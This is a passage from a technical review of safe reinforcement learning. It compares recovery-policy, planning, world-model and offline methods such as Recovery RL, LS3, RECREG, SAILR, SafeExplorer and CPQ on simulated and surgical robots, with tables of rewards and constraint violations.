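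Thomas and colleagues tested this method on four simulated walking and running robots, with five seeds each. They ran Recovery RL, the Lagrangian method, Srinivasan's method and Reward Constrained Policy Optimization from Thananjeyan's published code, and followed the same tuning procedure. Their method earned similar or higher rewards with far fewer violations. This is the best independent evidence for joint optimisation, because it uses the original code and doesn't depend on a recovery policy.

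The comparison by Thomas and colleagues has two weaknesses as a test of recovery policies. First, it included only the directly trained recovery policy and left out the planning version, which also learns a model. Their result may therefore owe as much to the learned model as to the single policy, though the model alone isn't enough, since the same learner without the penalty had more violations. Second, the robots also had to learn to walk, and none of the tasks involved obstacles or objects. Their method took up to 72 hours to run on one graphics processor.

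More recent comparisons give similar results but add little detail. *Skill-based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Risk Planning* (2025) introduced a method that matched Recovery RL's performance on a simulated Cheetah and did better on three other walking robots, over three runs per method. None of these independent tests includes Thananjeyan's block tasks or the surgical robot, so Recovery RL's strongest result, on Object Extraction, still hasn't been independently checked.

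#### Safe in the end, but not on the way

Joint optimisation looks worse if violations during training count as much as those of the finished policy. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for fast simulation, measures how far each method's cost exceeds its budget, averaged over training. On a task where a humanoid robot must keep to a speed limit, all but one of the methods exceeded the budget during training, although all met it at the end. P3O, a penalty-based method, learned faster than both Lagrangian methods on five of eight tasks but had the largest overshoot on all but one. On the humanoid task, its average cost was more than double the budget.

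Daneshmand and colleagues found a similar gap with a ready-made recovery controller and a hand-defined safe region. On the four-legged Ant, their method reached the required performance in all ten runs, while none of the five rival methods did in any run. Their setup is easier than Recovery RL's in that the agent doesn't have to learn the boundary of the safe region.

How much reward an agent loses to overrides depends on how good the overrides are. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* tested a filter that guarantees safety by checking where an action would lead. On two tasks, reaching a goal and following a circle, the agent stayed safe throughout training and earned as much reward as an unconstrained learner, and sometimes more. So a second policy needn't reduce the task policy's reward, but Recovery RL has to learn its recovery zone from a few thousand recordings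 and has no safety guarantee.

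## Recovery from camera images: planning compared with a directly trained policy

Recovery RL has two versions that use the same switching rule but find the recovery action differently. In the model-free version, a neural network outputs the action directly. In the model-based version, the robot learns to predict the effects of its actions, simulates many sequences of actions, and takes the first action of the sequence with the lowest total risk. Planning is harder from camera images alone, because the robot has to predict what the camera will show.

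### The directly trained policy

To train the model-free recovery policy, the algorithm uses the safety critic to estimate the risk of the policy's action in a recorded state. It calculates how this estimate would change if the action changed slightly, and how the action would change if each weight in the policy network changed slightly. It multiplies the two to get each weight's effect on the estimated risk, then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the estimate.

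Suppose the dot has a wall on its right, the policy pushes it right, and the critic estimates a risk of 0.60. If turning the push to the left lowers the estimate, the update turns the policy's push slightly left. After many such updates, the policy pushes left in this state and in similar ones.

A directly trained policy does all its searching during training. When the robot needs a recovery action, it runs the policy network once, which takes very little computing time. But errors in the critic can lead to errors in the policy.

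### Planning step by step

The model-based version has no policy network for recovery. For tasks in which the agent knows its position, Thananjeyan and colleagues used PETS, a planning algorithm from 2018. It trains five networks to predict a range of likely next states from the current state and action. When the task policy proposes an action in the recovery zone, the planner chooses a replacement.

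1. It draws 400 random sequences of actions, each as long as the planning horizon H.
2. It simulates every sequence from the current state. A simulated run uses the same one of the five networks from start to finish, so the runs spread out where the networks disagree.
3. The safety critic scores each predicted state together with the action planned for it, and the planner adds up the scores:

   total risk = Q̂_risk(ŝₜ, aₜ) + Q̂_risk(ŝₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁) + … + Q̂_risk(ŝₜ₊H, aₜ₊H)

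4. It keeps the 40 sequences with the lowest totals and draws 400 new ones that resemble them.
5. It repeats the simulation, scoring and selection for five rounds in all.
6. The robot executes only the first action of the best sequence. If the task policy's next proposal is also too risky, the planner starts again from the state that the robot has actually reached.

Replanning at every step limits the harm from bad predictions, since each plan begins from a real state, but it takes a lot of computation. The planning horizon was 5 steps in Navigation 1 and 2, 10 in Image Maze, and 15 in Maze and the block tasks. With a horizon of 15, five rounds of 400 sequences require at least 30,000 predicted steps to choose one action.

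### Compressing the camera image

A colour image of 48 by 64 pixels, the size the surgical robot used, contains 9,216 numbers. Most of them describe the background and are irrelevant to the robot's next action. Image-based planners therefore usually compress each image with an autoencoder, a pair of networks. The encoder turns the image into a short list of numbers, called a code, and the decoder rebuilds an approximation of the image from the code. Training reduces the difference between the original and the rebuilt image, so the code has to keep the information most needed to rebuild it. The space of possible codes is called the latent space.

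For images, Thananjeyan and colleagues used a variational autoencoder, whose encoder outputs a mean and a variance for each number in the code that represents an image. They trained it together with a small network that predicts the next code from the current code and the action, so the planner can simulate the future as a series of codes.

Compression can remove details that matter for safety. The autoencoder can leave out an obstacle that covers 12 of the image's 3,072 pixels (0.4%) and still rebuild the image almost perfectly. A planner that works with these codes would then have no information about the obstacle. A code made from a single image also can't record speed. This is a minor problem for the surgical robot, which moves its tip by small changes of position, but a serious one for a fast car.

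### Comparing the two versions

Planning beat the comparison methods on all six simulated tasks, while the directly trained policy beat them only on the four navigation tasks. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that planning compensates better for errors in the critic, but they did not test this.

Planning may compensate for errors in the critic by looking ahead. Suppose the critic gives a push along a wall a risk of 0.05, although the push will bring the dot closer to the wall. The directly trained policy may settle on this push. The planner adds the critic's scores for the next two predicted steps, say 0.40 and 0.65, for a total of 1.10. A push away from the wall with scores of 0.15, 0.05 and 0.02 totals only 0.22, so the planner chooses it. With a perfect critic, the first score would already reflect the later danger, and looking ahead would help much less.

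The settings are another possible explanation. The table shows how many steps before an otherwise certain violation the recovery policy would take over if the critic were exact. These numbers are calculated from the published risk discounts and thresholds.

| Task | Warning, directly trained | Warning, planning | Planning horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | 5 steps | 5 steps | 5 steps |
| Navigation 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
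| Maze | 2 | 2 | 15 |
| Image Maze | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Object Extraction | 4 | 6 | 15 |
| Object Extraction, moving obstacle | 6 | 8 | 15 |

The planner had two more steps of warning only on the two tasks where it did better. The researchers tuned both versions, so the directly trained policy presumably did no better with a deeper zone, but they published no comparison at equal settings. They could also have separated the benefit of searching from the benefit of looking ahead by testing a planner with a horizon of zero, which would search for the action with the lowest risk score without predicting future states.

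Better recovery actions also can't help if the critic misses the danger. In the moving-obstacle task, the planner was in control during only 27% of the violations in its runs. In the rest, the critic had rated the task policy's action as safe. On the surgical robot, Thananjeyan and colleagues ran only the directly trained version and gave no reason for leaving out the planner. The critic missed the danger in every violation on the robot, so a planner with the same critic and threshold would probably not have prevented them.

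### LS3: planning every action

*LS3* (Wilcox, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) drops the separate recovery policy and uses one planner to choose every action from camera images. Four of its five authors had also worked on Recovery RL.

Their method compresses each image into a code of 32 numbers and learns to predict how the code changes. The planner simulates sequences of actions and accepts a sequence only if every predicted code has a low probability of violating the constraint and the last code is likely to lie in the safe set, which contains states from which the robot has completed the task before. It looks for the accepted sequence with the highest expected reward. The robot must always have a plan that leads to the safe set, but it makes a new plan at every step, so it doesn't have to return there. Eysenbach's group required a way back to the starting state, whereas this planner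 needs only a way to some state from which the robot has succeeded.

The safe set is the output of a classifier that learns to separate codes seen in successful episodes from the rest. Failed episodes often begin in safe states, so labeling states only by whether their episode succeeded would mark some safe states as unsafe. The training target for a state is therefore the larger of its own label and the classifier's discounted output for the next state. With a discount of 0.9, a state from a failed episode still gets a target of 0.9 if the next state scores 1.

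Wilcox and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tasks with ten random seeds each. The tasks were to steer a dot around an obstacle, move a two-jointed arm to a target without entering a forbidden area, and push three blocks forward without knocking them off course. The Recovery RL baseline started from the same kind of successful demonstrations. Each cell gives the share of training episodes that ended in success, then the share with a violation.

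| Task | Recovery RL | LS3 without the safe set | LS3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 0%, 0.1% | 81.8%, 1.9% | 98.8%, 0.5% |
| Reaching | 47.3%, 14.2% | 73.6%, 24.7% | 87.0%, 10.2% |
| Pushing | 46.6%, 5.4% | 36.6%, 12.2% | 64.8%, 10.7% |

LS3 succeeded more often than Recovery RL on every task but had more violations on two of them. Wilcox and colleagues explain that an agent that makes little progress spends less time near danger. This explanation fits the navigation task, where Recovery RL never reached the goal. It doesn't fully account for the pushing task, where Recovery RL had about 12 violations per 100 successes and LS3 had about 17.

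LS3 was also tested on a surgical robot, which had to guide the end of a cable to a target without the cable or the arm touching an obstacle. The model therefore had to predict how the cable would bend. In three runs per method, LS3 improved on the demonstrations and had fewer violations than Recovery RL, which never learned the task. This shows that planning from images can work on real hardware, but not that planning finds better recovery actions than a trained network, because LS3 also used earlier successes to restrict exploration and Recovery RL did not.

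The encoder learns only from the initial recordings, while the other networks keep learning during practice. If the robot later meets an object that looks different from anything in those recordings, the encoder may not represent it properly, and further practice won't correct that. Wilcox and colleagues left limits on speed and acceleration to future work.

### Learning a safety filter inside a world model

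A world model can also be used to train a safety filter that works without planning. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) applied Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, the control technique that had inspired Recovery RL, to the codes of a learned world model. Reachability analysis scores a state by how close the system will come to failure if it does its best to avoid failing. The filter learned these scores by reinforcement learning on imagined sequences of codes. To find a safe action, it scores every action in a short list for the current code and takes the best one, so it needs neither a simulated future nor a policy network.

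The researchers describe how to start each imagined training episode as an important detail. An agent in a simulator can restart from any valid state, but a randomly chosen code may not correspond to any real scene, and a filter trained on such codes learns about situations that can't happen.

The researchers tested the filter on a simulated car that had to avoid a fixed obstacle. They acknowledged that this task doesn't need a latent space, but its state has so few dimensions that they could compute the correct answer on a grid. Comparing a filter with that answer can reveal mistakes about unsafe states that the agent never visited, which violation counts miss. This comparison is hard to repeat for manipulation, because a grid with 100 cells per dimension has a million cells for three dimensions and 10²⁰ for ten. The researchers also trained a second filter on the car's true state, using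 the same software and settings, to measure how much a filter loses by working from latent codes.

### RECREG with a world model

The neural-network version of RECREG uses a world model to determine when to intervene and a trained network to choose the recovery action. Goodall and Belardinelli built it on DreamerV3, a general-purpose algorithm that learns a world model and trains its policies on experience simulated by that model. Thananjeyan's group had suggested something similar in 2020, using the planner's dynamics model to check whether future actions would enter the recovery zone, but did not test it.

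Before an action, the world model simulates 512 futures. Each starts with the action the task policy proposes, and the safe policy (RECREG's name for the recovery policy) chooses all later actions. If more than 1% of the futures, meaning at least six, contain a violation, the safe policy takes over. The simulations run for 30 or 50 steps, depending on the task.

The world model's memory helps with the Seaquest rule about surfacing within 30 steps of picking up a diver, because no single image shows how long ago the pickup was. Goodall and Belardinelli also trained the part that predicts violations together with the rest of the world model, so the codes have to keep the information that predicts violations, even if it takes up very few pixels. LS3 instead trains its encoder before the classifier that detects violations.

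The second Seaquest rule requires the agent to surface only with a diver on board, never run out of oxygen, and never get hit. The table also includes two Safety Gym tasks in which the robot saw only images from a forward-facing camera. Each cell gives the reward and then the violation rate, both averaged over five seeds.

| Task | DreamerV3 without constraints | DreamerV3 with a Lagrangian | Earlier shield | RECREG |
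|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest, combined rule | 2,440, 0.053% | 706, 0.098% | 2,350, 0.042% | 3,140, 0.044% |
| Seaquest, 30-step rule | 2,440, 0.179% | 580, 0.019% | 2,480, 0.020% | 2,700, 0.025% |
| PointGoal2 | 20.6, 18.8% | 12.7, 3.4% | 6.4, 1.3% | 7.9, 2.1% |
| CarGoal1 | 17.4, 8.4% | 11.2, 4.4% | 7.3, 0.6% | 7.6, 0.4% |

RECREG succeeded most clearly on the 30-step rule, where it cut violations by a factor of seven without lowering the reward. On the combined rule it cut them by only about a sixth. Goodall and Belardinelli point out that this rule closely matches good play, so the unconstrained agent already rarely broke it. RECREG's higher rewards on Seaquest may not reflect a real improvement, since the gaps to the unconstrained agent are small compared with the variation between runs.

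On the two Safety Gym tasks, RECREG had far fewer violations than the unconstrained agent but earned less than half the reward. The Lagrangian version earned more reward than RECREG but had more violations. The researchers' earlier shield again did about as well as RECREG, so the experiments give little evidence that RECREG's new way of checking actions is better.

### Prediction error, computing time and violation data

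A longer simulation can detect danger earlier, but its errors also have more time to build up. Goodall and Belardinelli proved a limit on this buildup for problems with finitely many states. If the model's probabilities for the next state are off by at most α, its probabilities for sequences of t steps are off by at most αt. An error of 0.1% per step can therefore grow to 3% over 30 steps, three times the threshold at which RECREG intervenes. This is the worst case, and errors often partly cancel out. But for the proof to apply with the error tolerance that the researchers list, the model's error would have to stay below about 0.03% per step, which is very hard to verify for a network that predicts codes of images.

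Estimating risk from a limited number of simulated futures adds another error. If the true risk is 1%, an estimate from 512 futures will typically be off by about 0.4 percentage points in either direction. Reaching the listed tolerance and confidence requires more than 100,000 futures under the paper's formula, though the formula covers the worst case and rare events need fewer.

Recovery RL's planner can use a shorter horizon because the critic's score for the last predicted step already includes the risk beyond it. Five steps can therefore be enough on the navigation tasks. RECREG can optionally estimate later risk for the same purpose.

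Checking and planning take time at every step. In Goodall and Belardinelli's experiments, RECREG took about twice as long to train as unmodified DreamerV3, with runs on Seaquest lasting from eight hours to a day. A video game is paused while the agent computes. A robot arm can often hold still while it plans, but a car or a walking robot can't, and a late recovery action may be useless. A directly trained policy is the safer choice if the robot has only a few milliseconds to react.

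Planning still requires violation data. A dynamics model may correctly predict that a block will tilt, but the planner needs a critic or classifier to classify the tilt as unsafe. Both versions of Recovery RL use the same recorded violations for this, and LS3 needs recorded successes as well. The neural-network version of RECREG starts without recordings, so the agent has to commit the violations that its world model learns from.

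Planning makes fuller use of the recordings, because the model can learn how the gripper and blocks move from every transition recorded for Object Extraction, whether or not it contains a violation. But the lack of recorded escapes is a problem for planning too. The planner has to compare action sequences that differ from anything in the data, and because it picks the one with the lowest total estimated risk out of about 2,000, it favours sequences whose risk the model and the critic underestimate.

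It is unclear how many more violations a robot needs when it learns from images instead of exact positions. Thananjeyan and colleagues supplied about three times as many for Image Maze as for Maze, even though the route in Image Maze was shorter. They didn't test whether Image Maze needed that many.

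## Experiments on training the task policy while another policy overrides it

During an override, the task policy proposes one action, but the reward and next state come from another. The learning algorithm must assign that outcome to one of the two actions. This problem arises whether a planner or a trained network chooses the recovery action.

Suppose the dot is 10 units from its goal, with a wall in between. Let the reward be 1 minus a hundredth of the remaining distance, which rescales the point robot's usual reward to lie between 0 and 1. The task policy proposes a push to the right, into the wall. The recovery policy pushes left instead, leaving the dot 11 units from the goal with a reward of 0.89.

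Recovery RL, RECREG, SEVI and SafeExplorer each handle training the task policy under overrides differently. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021) proposed another method for a system called SAILR in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*.

| System | What the task policy learns from the overridden step |
|---|---|
| SEVI | Pushing left earned 0.89 |
| Recovery RL | Pushing right earned 0.89 and moved the dot left |
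| RECREG | Pushing right is worth 0, and pushing left earned 0.89 |
| SAILR | Pushing right earned −1 and ended the episode |
| SafeExplorer | The step drops out of the policy gradient, but its consequences count towards the actions that led to it |

### Crediting the outcome to the proposed action

Storing the executed action accurately records that pushing left earned 0.89, but it records nothing about pushing right. The task policy's critic has to estimate the value of pushing right from other states, where pushing towards the goal usually worked, so the task policy may keep proposing it. Thananjeyan and colleagues gave this reason for relabelling the step with the proposed action. Without relabelling, their agent rarely succeeded on Object Extraction.

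SEVI stores the executed action anyway. This may do less harm in SEVI because its recovery policy learned from a person's demonstrations of how to escape danger, so the stored actions are mostly good examples of what to do near it.

Relabelling treats the override as part of the environment, so an action inside the recovery zone has the effect of the recovery policy's action, and an action outside it has its normal effect. The relabelled records are consistent with these altered dynamics, so any standard off-policy algorithm can learn from them.

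However, proposing a push to the right now has the same outcome as proposing the recovery policy's own push to the left, so training does not favor the safe proposal. Overrides usually delay the dot by moving it away from the goal, which is probably why they became rare in the maze. But if the recovery policy carries the dot somewhere useful, the task policy can learn to trigger it. This becomes dangerous if the recovery policy sometimes fails or if someone switches it off after training.

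### Giving rejected actions a value of zero

Goodall and Belardinelli raise a related objection. Early in training, an inaccurate critic may let unsafe actions through, and the task policy may learn that they earn high rewards. It can then get stuck proposing them. The researchers argue that relabelling doesn't solve this problem, which they observed in their own earlier work in robotics environments.

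After an override, RECREG therefore sets the learning target for the rejected action to zero and updates the executed action with its real outcome. In the example, a dot that kept earning about 0.89 per step with a discount of 0.99 would have a value of about 89, so a rejected action valued at zero looks much worse than any reasonable alternative.

Goodall and Belardinelli proved that this rule leads to the best task policy among those that use only permitted actions, if rewards are never negative. The point robot's original reward is minus the distance, so every real action has a negative value. Zero would then be the best value available, and the task policy would learn to propose actions that the system rejects. Adding a constant to every reward fixes this in a task with no fixed end. The condition that rewards are never negative can't hold for the reported rewards on Media Streaming,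 one of the paper's test tasks, where the average episode reward was about −21.

A mistaken rejection is also harder to correct under this rule than under relabelling. If the critic wrongly rejects a safe action, the task policy learns to avoid it, and the action's value can rise only after the critic improves and the policy tries the action again. The experiments don't show how much the rule itself helps, because RECREG and Recovery RL also define their recovery zones differently.

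### Ending the learner's episode at the override

Wagener and colleagues train the task policy as if each override ended the episode in failure. The robot continues under a backup policy, but the episode used for training stops at the rejected action, with a reward of −1. Since all other rewards lie between 0 and 1, triggering an override is worse than anything else the task policy can do from that state. The method discards everything that happens after the override, which wastes data if overrides come early in most episodes.

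SAILR also uses a different switching rule. Recovery RL compares the proposal's risk with a fixed threshold. SAILR compares it with the risk of the backup policy's action and overrides only if

Q_risk(s, a_task) − Q_risk(s, a_backup) > η

where η is a small margin. Suppose the dot is in a spot where the proposal and the backup action both have a risk of 0.9. Recovery RL would override the proposal, although the replacement is no safer. SAILR would let the task policy act.

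The relative rule also guarantees that every state has at least one permitted action, because the lowest-risk action can't be riskier than the backup policy's. The task policy can therefore always learn to avoid the penalty. With a fixed threshold, the system may reject every proposal in some states. A task policy might then learn to take a route that ends in the penalty if it earns enough reward along the way.

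Wagener and colleagues proved two results about the finished policy running without the backup. First, its risk exceeds the backup policy's by at most an amount that depends on the margin η, on errors in the risk estimates and on how well the learner solved the altered problem. The margin contributes η/(1 − γ), so with γ = 0.99 a margin of 0.001 can add 10 percentage points. Second, if the best policy would trigger an override with probability P, with the discount giving early steps more weight, the finished policy loses at most 2P of the largest possible return, plus the learner's error. If P is 10%, the loss is at most 20% plus that error.

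SAILR's backup policy has to be safe from the starting state, but it doesn't have to be safe everywhere or good at the task. In simulated robotics tasks, SAILR with PPO had a small fraction of the unsafe training episodes that standard safe reinforcement learning methods did, and its final policies performed well without interventions.

### Deriving SafeExplorer's estimator

SafeExplorer also trains the task policy with PPO, which assumes that the policy it is updating chose every action in the data. In Daneshmand and colleagues' setup, the recovery policy takes over whenever the robot's state leaves a safe region, whatever the task policy would have proposed. The region contains near-upright postures, measured by the height and tilt of the body. Daneshmand and colleagues aim to improve the expected return of the composite policy, and do so in four steps.

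1. The probability of a whole episode is a product of four kinds of factor: the probability of the starting state, the task policy's probability for each action it chose, the recovery policy's probability for each action it chose, and the environment's probability for each next state.
2. Training adjusts the task policy's weights, θ, to make episodes with high returns more likely. The right direction is the average over episodes of the return multiplied by the gradient of the log of the episode's probability.
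3. Taking the log turns the product into a sum. The starting state, the environment and the recovery policy don't depend on θ, so their terms have a gradient of zero.
4. Only the task policy's own actions remain:

   gradient = E[ R × Σ ∇ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) ], summed over the steps on which the task policy acted

Here R is the return of the whole episode, and ∇ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) is the change in weights that makes the action aₜ more likely. Suppose the task policy acts on steps 1, 2 and 5 of an episode and the recovery policy acts on steps 3 and 4. The update uses only the terms for steps 1, 2 and 5, but R includes the rewards from steps 3 and 4. If the recovery policy had failed and the robot had fallen, the low return would have made the actions on steps 1 and 2 less likely.

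The proof differentiates only the task policy's factors, so it never needs the log of the recovery policy's probability. PPO replaces the return with an estimate of how much better each action did than expected, and it reuses each batch of data several times. These changes make the full training update biased, even though the estimator is unbiased.

Importance weighting is the usual way to correct for data from another policy. It multiplies each sample by π_θ(a | s)/μ(a | s), where π_θ is the task policy and μ is the policy that chose the action. If the task policy would choose an action 10% of the time and the other policy chose it 50% of the time, the sample gets a weight of 0.2. This doesn't work when the task policy spreads its probability over a continuous range of actions, such as joint torques, and the recovery policy is deterministic. The recovery policy then puts all its probability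 on one exact action, so it has no probability density to use as the denominator. The ratio is undefined, and capping large weights doesn't fix this.

If the recovery policy has some randomness, the ratio is defined, but the two policies choose such different actions that a few samples get enormous weights. The variance of the weighted gradient was up to 13 orders of magnitude higher than that of SafeExplorer's estimator. Capping the weights at 10 controlled the variance, but the trained Ant earned 40% less reward.

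#### Relabelling in an on-policy algorithm

Daneshmand and colleagues say that Recovery RL's relabelling works in its original off-policy setting but biases an on-policy update. The second claim seems wrong for their own setup. Outside the safe region, the recovery policy ignores the task policy's proposed action, so the return doesn't depend on it. If the stored proposal is a fresh sample from the current task policy, its term in the gradient averages to zero, because making some actions more likely must make others less likely. Relabelling therefore adds noise to the basic policy gradient without biasing it. By contrast, an update that treats the recovery policy's actions as if the task policy had chosen them is biased.

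SafeExplorer's theorem also doesn't cover Recovery RL's switching rule, which checks the proposed action. Under this rule, changing the task policy's parameters θ changes how often it proposes unsafe actions, and so how often it is overridden. Dropping the overridden steps would ignore that effect, while relabelling would include it by scoring the proposed action. Relabelling is therefore the better choice for a critic that checks actions.

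SAILR ends the learner's episode when the backup policy overrides it, so the backup policy's actions never enter the training data. The paper's criticism that SAILR trains on data from both policies without a correction therefore does not apply.

### Two additions to the gradient

SafeExplorer computes the value of the state where each recovery begins from the recovery's outcome, because errors would build up over a long recovery if its critic learned the value. Recovery steps earn no reward during training, so a recovery that succeeds after k steps has a value of γᵏ times the value of the state where the task policy resumes. With γ = 0.99, a five-step recovery, about the average on HalfCheetah, keeps 95% of the later value. A 159-step recovery, the average on Ant, keeps about 20%. The lower return from long recoveries encourages the task policy to avoid them.

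If the robot and the recovery policy are both deterministic, error in the calculation can only come from the critic's value for the state where the task policy resumes. With random dynamics, the calculation uses a single sample of the possible outcomes.

The gradient uses no actions from outside the safe region, so the task policy doesn't learn from it what to do there. SafeExplorer therefore adds an imitation loss, which makes the recovery policy's actions more likely under the task policy. The loss uses only recoveries that ended back inside the region, so the task policy doesn't copy actions that led to a fall.

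### Results on three simulated robots

SafeExplorer's 255-, 43- and 21-fold reductions in falls are relative to PPO alone. The table adds four other methods, each averaged over ten runs. Two use PPO with the same recovery policy and switching rule. One relabels overridden steps as Recovery RL does, and the other also subtracts 1 from the reward on those steps.

| Method | HalfCheetah falls | Ant falls | Go1 falls | Ant reward |
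|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO alone | 3,899 | 37,600 | 17,458 | 259 |
| Relabelling | 1,298 | 51,987 | 1,753 | 76 |
| Relabelling with penalty | 1,135 | 55,202 | 5,410 | 70 |
| Constrained Policy Optimization | 17 | 838 | 37,364 | 1,153 |
| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 9 | 3,586 | 12,859 | 1,530 |
| SafeExplorer | 15 | 866 | 830 | 2,698 |

SafeExplorer didn't always have the fewest falls. On HalfCheetah, both single-policy methods, Constrained Policy Optimization and the Lagrangian method, were about as safe as SafeExplorer but earned about 2,750 in reward, compared with its 3,855. On Ant, Constrained Policy Optimization had about as many falls as SafeExplorer and earned less than half the reward. Both single-policy methods exceeded their limits on falls on Ant and Go1, by up to 19 times.

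The relabelling results are weak evidence about Recovery RL as a whole, because this version leaves out its learned safety critic and its off-policy training. They also depend on tuning. Doubling the maximum size of the safe region cut the method's falls on HalfCheetah from 2,852 to 1,557 in a separate batch of runs, still about 100 times SafeExplorer's count. On Go1, the best of three relabelling settings averaged 1,566 falls against SafeExplorer's 830, a difference that could be due to chance. SafeExplorer's reward on Go1 was clearly higher, at 5,509 against 3,808 for the highest-scoring relabelling setting.

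#### When recovery often fails

On Ant, where 8.7% of recoveries ended in a fall, the robot fell more often with relabelling than with PPO alone. Daneshmand and colleagues attribute this to a cycle in which the robot keeps leaving the safe region, the recovery policy keeps failing, and the task policy never learns to stay upright by itself.

The imitation loss seems to have broken that cycle. Adding it raised SafeExplorer's reward on Ant by 2,524, and the version with this loss was the only one to reach the required performance in all ten runs. In one run of each version, recoveries succeeded 91.3% of the time with the imitation loss and 70.4% without it, even though both used the same recovery policy. The task policy trained with imitation also left the safe region about half as often. It may have learned to stay near states from which the weak recovery policy could still return it to the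 safe region.

The evidence for the unbiased gradient on its own is weaker. With a learned critic and no imitation, it gave the lowest HalfCheetah reward of any version, 1,982. A version with the biased gradient and without either addition had 11, 5.2 and 3.4 times as many falls as SafeExplorer on the three robots, but it earned similar or higher rewards on HalfCheetah and Go1. These two versions differ in three ways, so the comparison can't show how many falls the bias caused.

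Daneshmand and colleagues also switched the recovery policy off after training. On Ant, SafeExplorer's task policy still scored 3,124 and fell 90 times in the test, while the policy trained with PPO alone scored 299 and fell 939 times. On Go1, the task policy did worse without the recovery policy, which was still controlling about 5% of steps at the end of training. The researchers recommend leaving the recovery policy in place permanently.

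### What the method needs

The designer has to supply a working recovery policy, a definition of the safe region and a schedule for enlarging the region during training. A poor recovery policy can be worse than none. On Walker2D, another simulated two-legged robot, weak recovery policies led to about three times as many falls as PPO alone and prevented the robot from learning the task. Daneshmand and colleagues recommend first testing a recovery policy by starting the robot in states that would otherwise lead to a fall and counting how often the policy prevents it.

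The size of the safe region also matters. In a separate test on Go1 with a much wider region, the recovery policy almost never acted, and SafeExplorer reduced falls by a factor of only 1.6. The researchers set the final sizes by checking that interventions became less frequent during training and did not search systematically for the best values.

They ran no experiments on hardware. Training would have taken about 111 hours of robot time on HalfCheetah or Ant and about 44 hours on Go1, compared with roughly 20 minutes in an earlier demonstration of a real robot learning to walk. They suggest the estimator could also help fine-tune a policy first trained in simulation, but they didn't test that.

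## Tests on fixed datasets that contain violations

Most of the systems described so far learn by practising their task, so they can cause violations during training. Offline safe reinforcement learning instead trains a policy entirely from a fixed set of recordings, some of them unsafe. Training therefore causes no violations, but the algorithm cannot check its estimates by acting on them. Most methods are designed to keep the average cost per episode below a limit rather than to prevent every violation.

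### When no recording contradicts the critic

Suppose the dot is 6 units from a wall, and the recordings from that position contain only gentle pushes towards the wall, of strength 1 and 2. None of them led to a collision, so the critic learns a risk close to 0 for both. It probably extends this pattern to a push of strength 8 and gives it a risk close to 0 as well, because no recorded case contradicts that estimate. In the recordings, harder pushes also bring the dot closer to the goal, so the estimated reward for strength 8 is high. A policy trained for high reward and low risk will choose that push and hit the wall.

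This extrapolation error also spreads backwards. If the policy would choose the untried push next, the false 0 enters the training target for the step before, and the earlier state starts to look safe too. A robot that practised would hit the wall, record the collision and correct the estimate, but in offline learning the error remains until someone uses the policy.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that small estimation errors matter more under a cost limit. When an algorithm only maximises reward, a slight bias in its estimates rarely changes the result much. With a limit, slightly underestimating the cost can switch off the safety penalty, and slightly overestimating it can make the policy far too cautious.

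Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021) argue in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* that the obvious remedy, adding a Lagrange multiplier for the cost and forcing the policy to stay close to the recorded behaviour, can impose conflicting requirements. If half the recorded actions in some state are unsafe, a policy that matches the recordings is unsafe there half the time. Deleting the unsafe recordings removes the conflict but also discards their high-reward transitions. Ideally, the algorithm would do what researchers call stitching, joining safe stretches from many recordings, including recordings that ended badly.

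### Penalising untried actions

The method that Xu and colleagues propose, CPQ, makes untried actions look costly. It trains the cost critic in the usual way but adds a term that raises the estimate for unfamiliar actions:

loss = (Q_c(s, a) − target)² − α × Q_c(s, a_new)

Here a_new is an action from the current policy that doesn't resemble the recorded ones. To recognise such actions, the algorithm first trains a variational autoencoder on the recorded states and actions. It treats a proposed action as unfamiliar if the action's code is too far from the typical codes. The weight α grows until the estimated cost of unfamiliar actions reaches 1.5 times the limit.

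The reward critic then uses the value of the next action if that action's estimated cost is within the limit, and 0 otherwise. The policy learns to maximise the reward estimate under the same rule. With a limit of 10, an unfamiliar push with an estimated cost of 15 has a value of 0, whatever reward the critic would otherwise predict, so a recorded push with a cost of 6 and a positive reward ranks higher. As in RECREG, a value of 0 is a penalty only if rewards are never negative, which Xu and colleagues assume.

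They also prove that a suitable α pushes the estimated cost of out-of-distribution actions above the limit. The proof divides by an action's probability in the dataset, so it covers rare actions but not actions that never appear.

CPQ was tested on three simulated walking robots with a limit on motor torque. Each dataset held two million transitions, half from a safe policy with low reward and half from an unsafe one with high reward. CPQ stayed within the limit and earned more reward than the Lagrangian methods. Its torque was sometimes well below the limit because the autoencoder misclassified some familiar actions as unfamiliar.

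### Reweighting the recordings

COptiDICE, which Jongmin Lee and colleagues published in 2022, learns a weight for each recorded transition. The weight is the share of time a new policy would spend on that state-action pair, divided by that pair's share of the recordings. A weighted average over the recordings then gives the new policy's reward and cost without running it.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 recorded transitions pass close to a hazard, with a reward of 10 and a cost of 1, and the other 900 take a longer route, with a reward of 4 and no cost. The average cost is 0.1. If the limit is 0.05, the transitions near the hazard get a weight of 0.5 and the others about 1.06, and the average reward falls from 4.6 to 4.3. The weights must also describe a policy that enters each state as often as it leaves it, and the algorithm penalises weights far from 1. The policy then imitates the recorded transitions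 in proportion to their weights.

The method can't build a plan on an untried action because the dataset has no transition to weight for it. But neural networks produce the weights and can get them wrong, especially if the dataset contains only a few examples of a risky state.

### Asking for a reward and a cost

The Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) replaces the critics with a Transformer, the type of sequence model used in language models. The network reads the last few steps of a recording, each made up of the reward still to come in that episode, the cost still to come, the state and the action. It learns to predict the recorded action by minimising the squared error.

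At run time, the user sets the first two numbers. If these are a reward of 60 and a cost of 10, and the first step earns a reward of 2 and a cost of 1, the targets for the remaining steps become a reward of 58 and a cost of 9. The user can change the cost limit without retraining, whereas a Lagrangian method builds the limit into its training.

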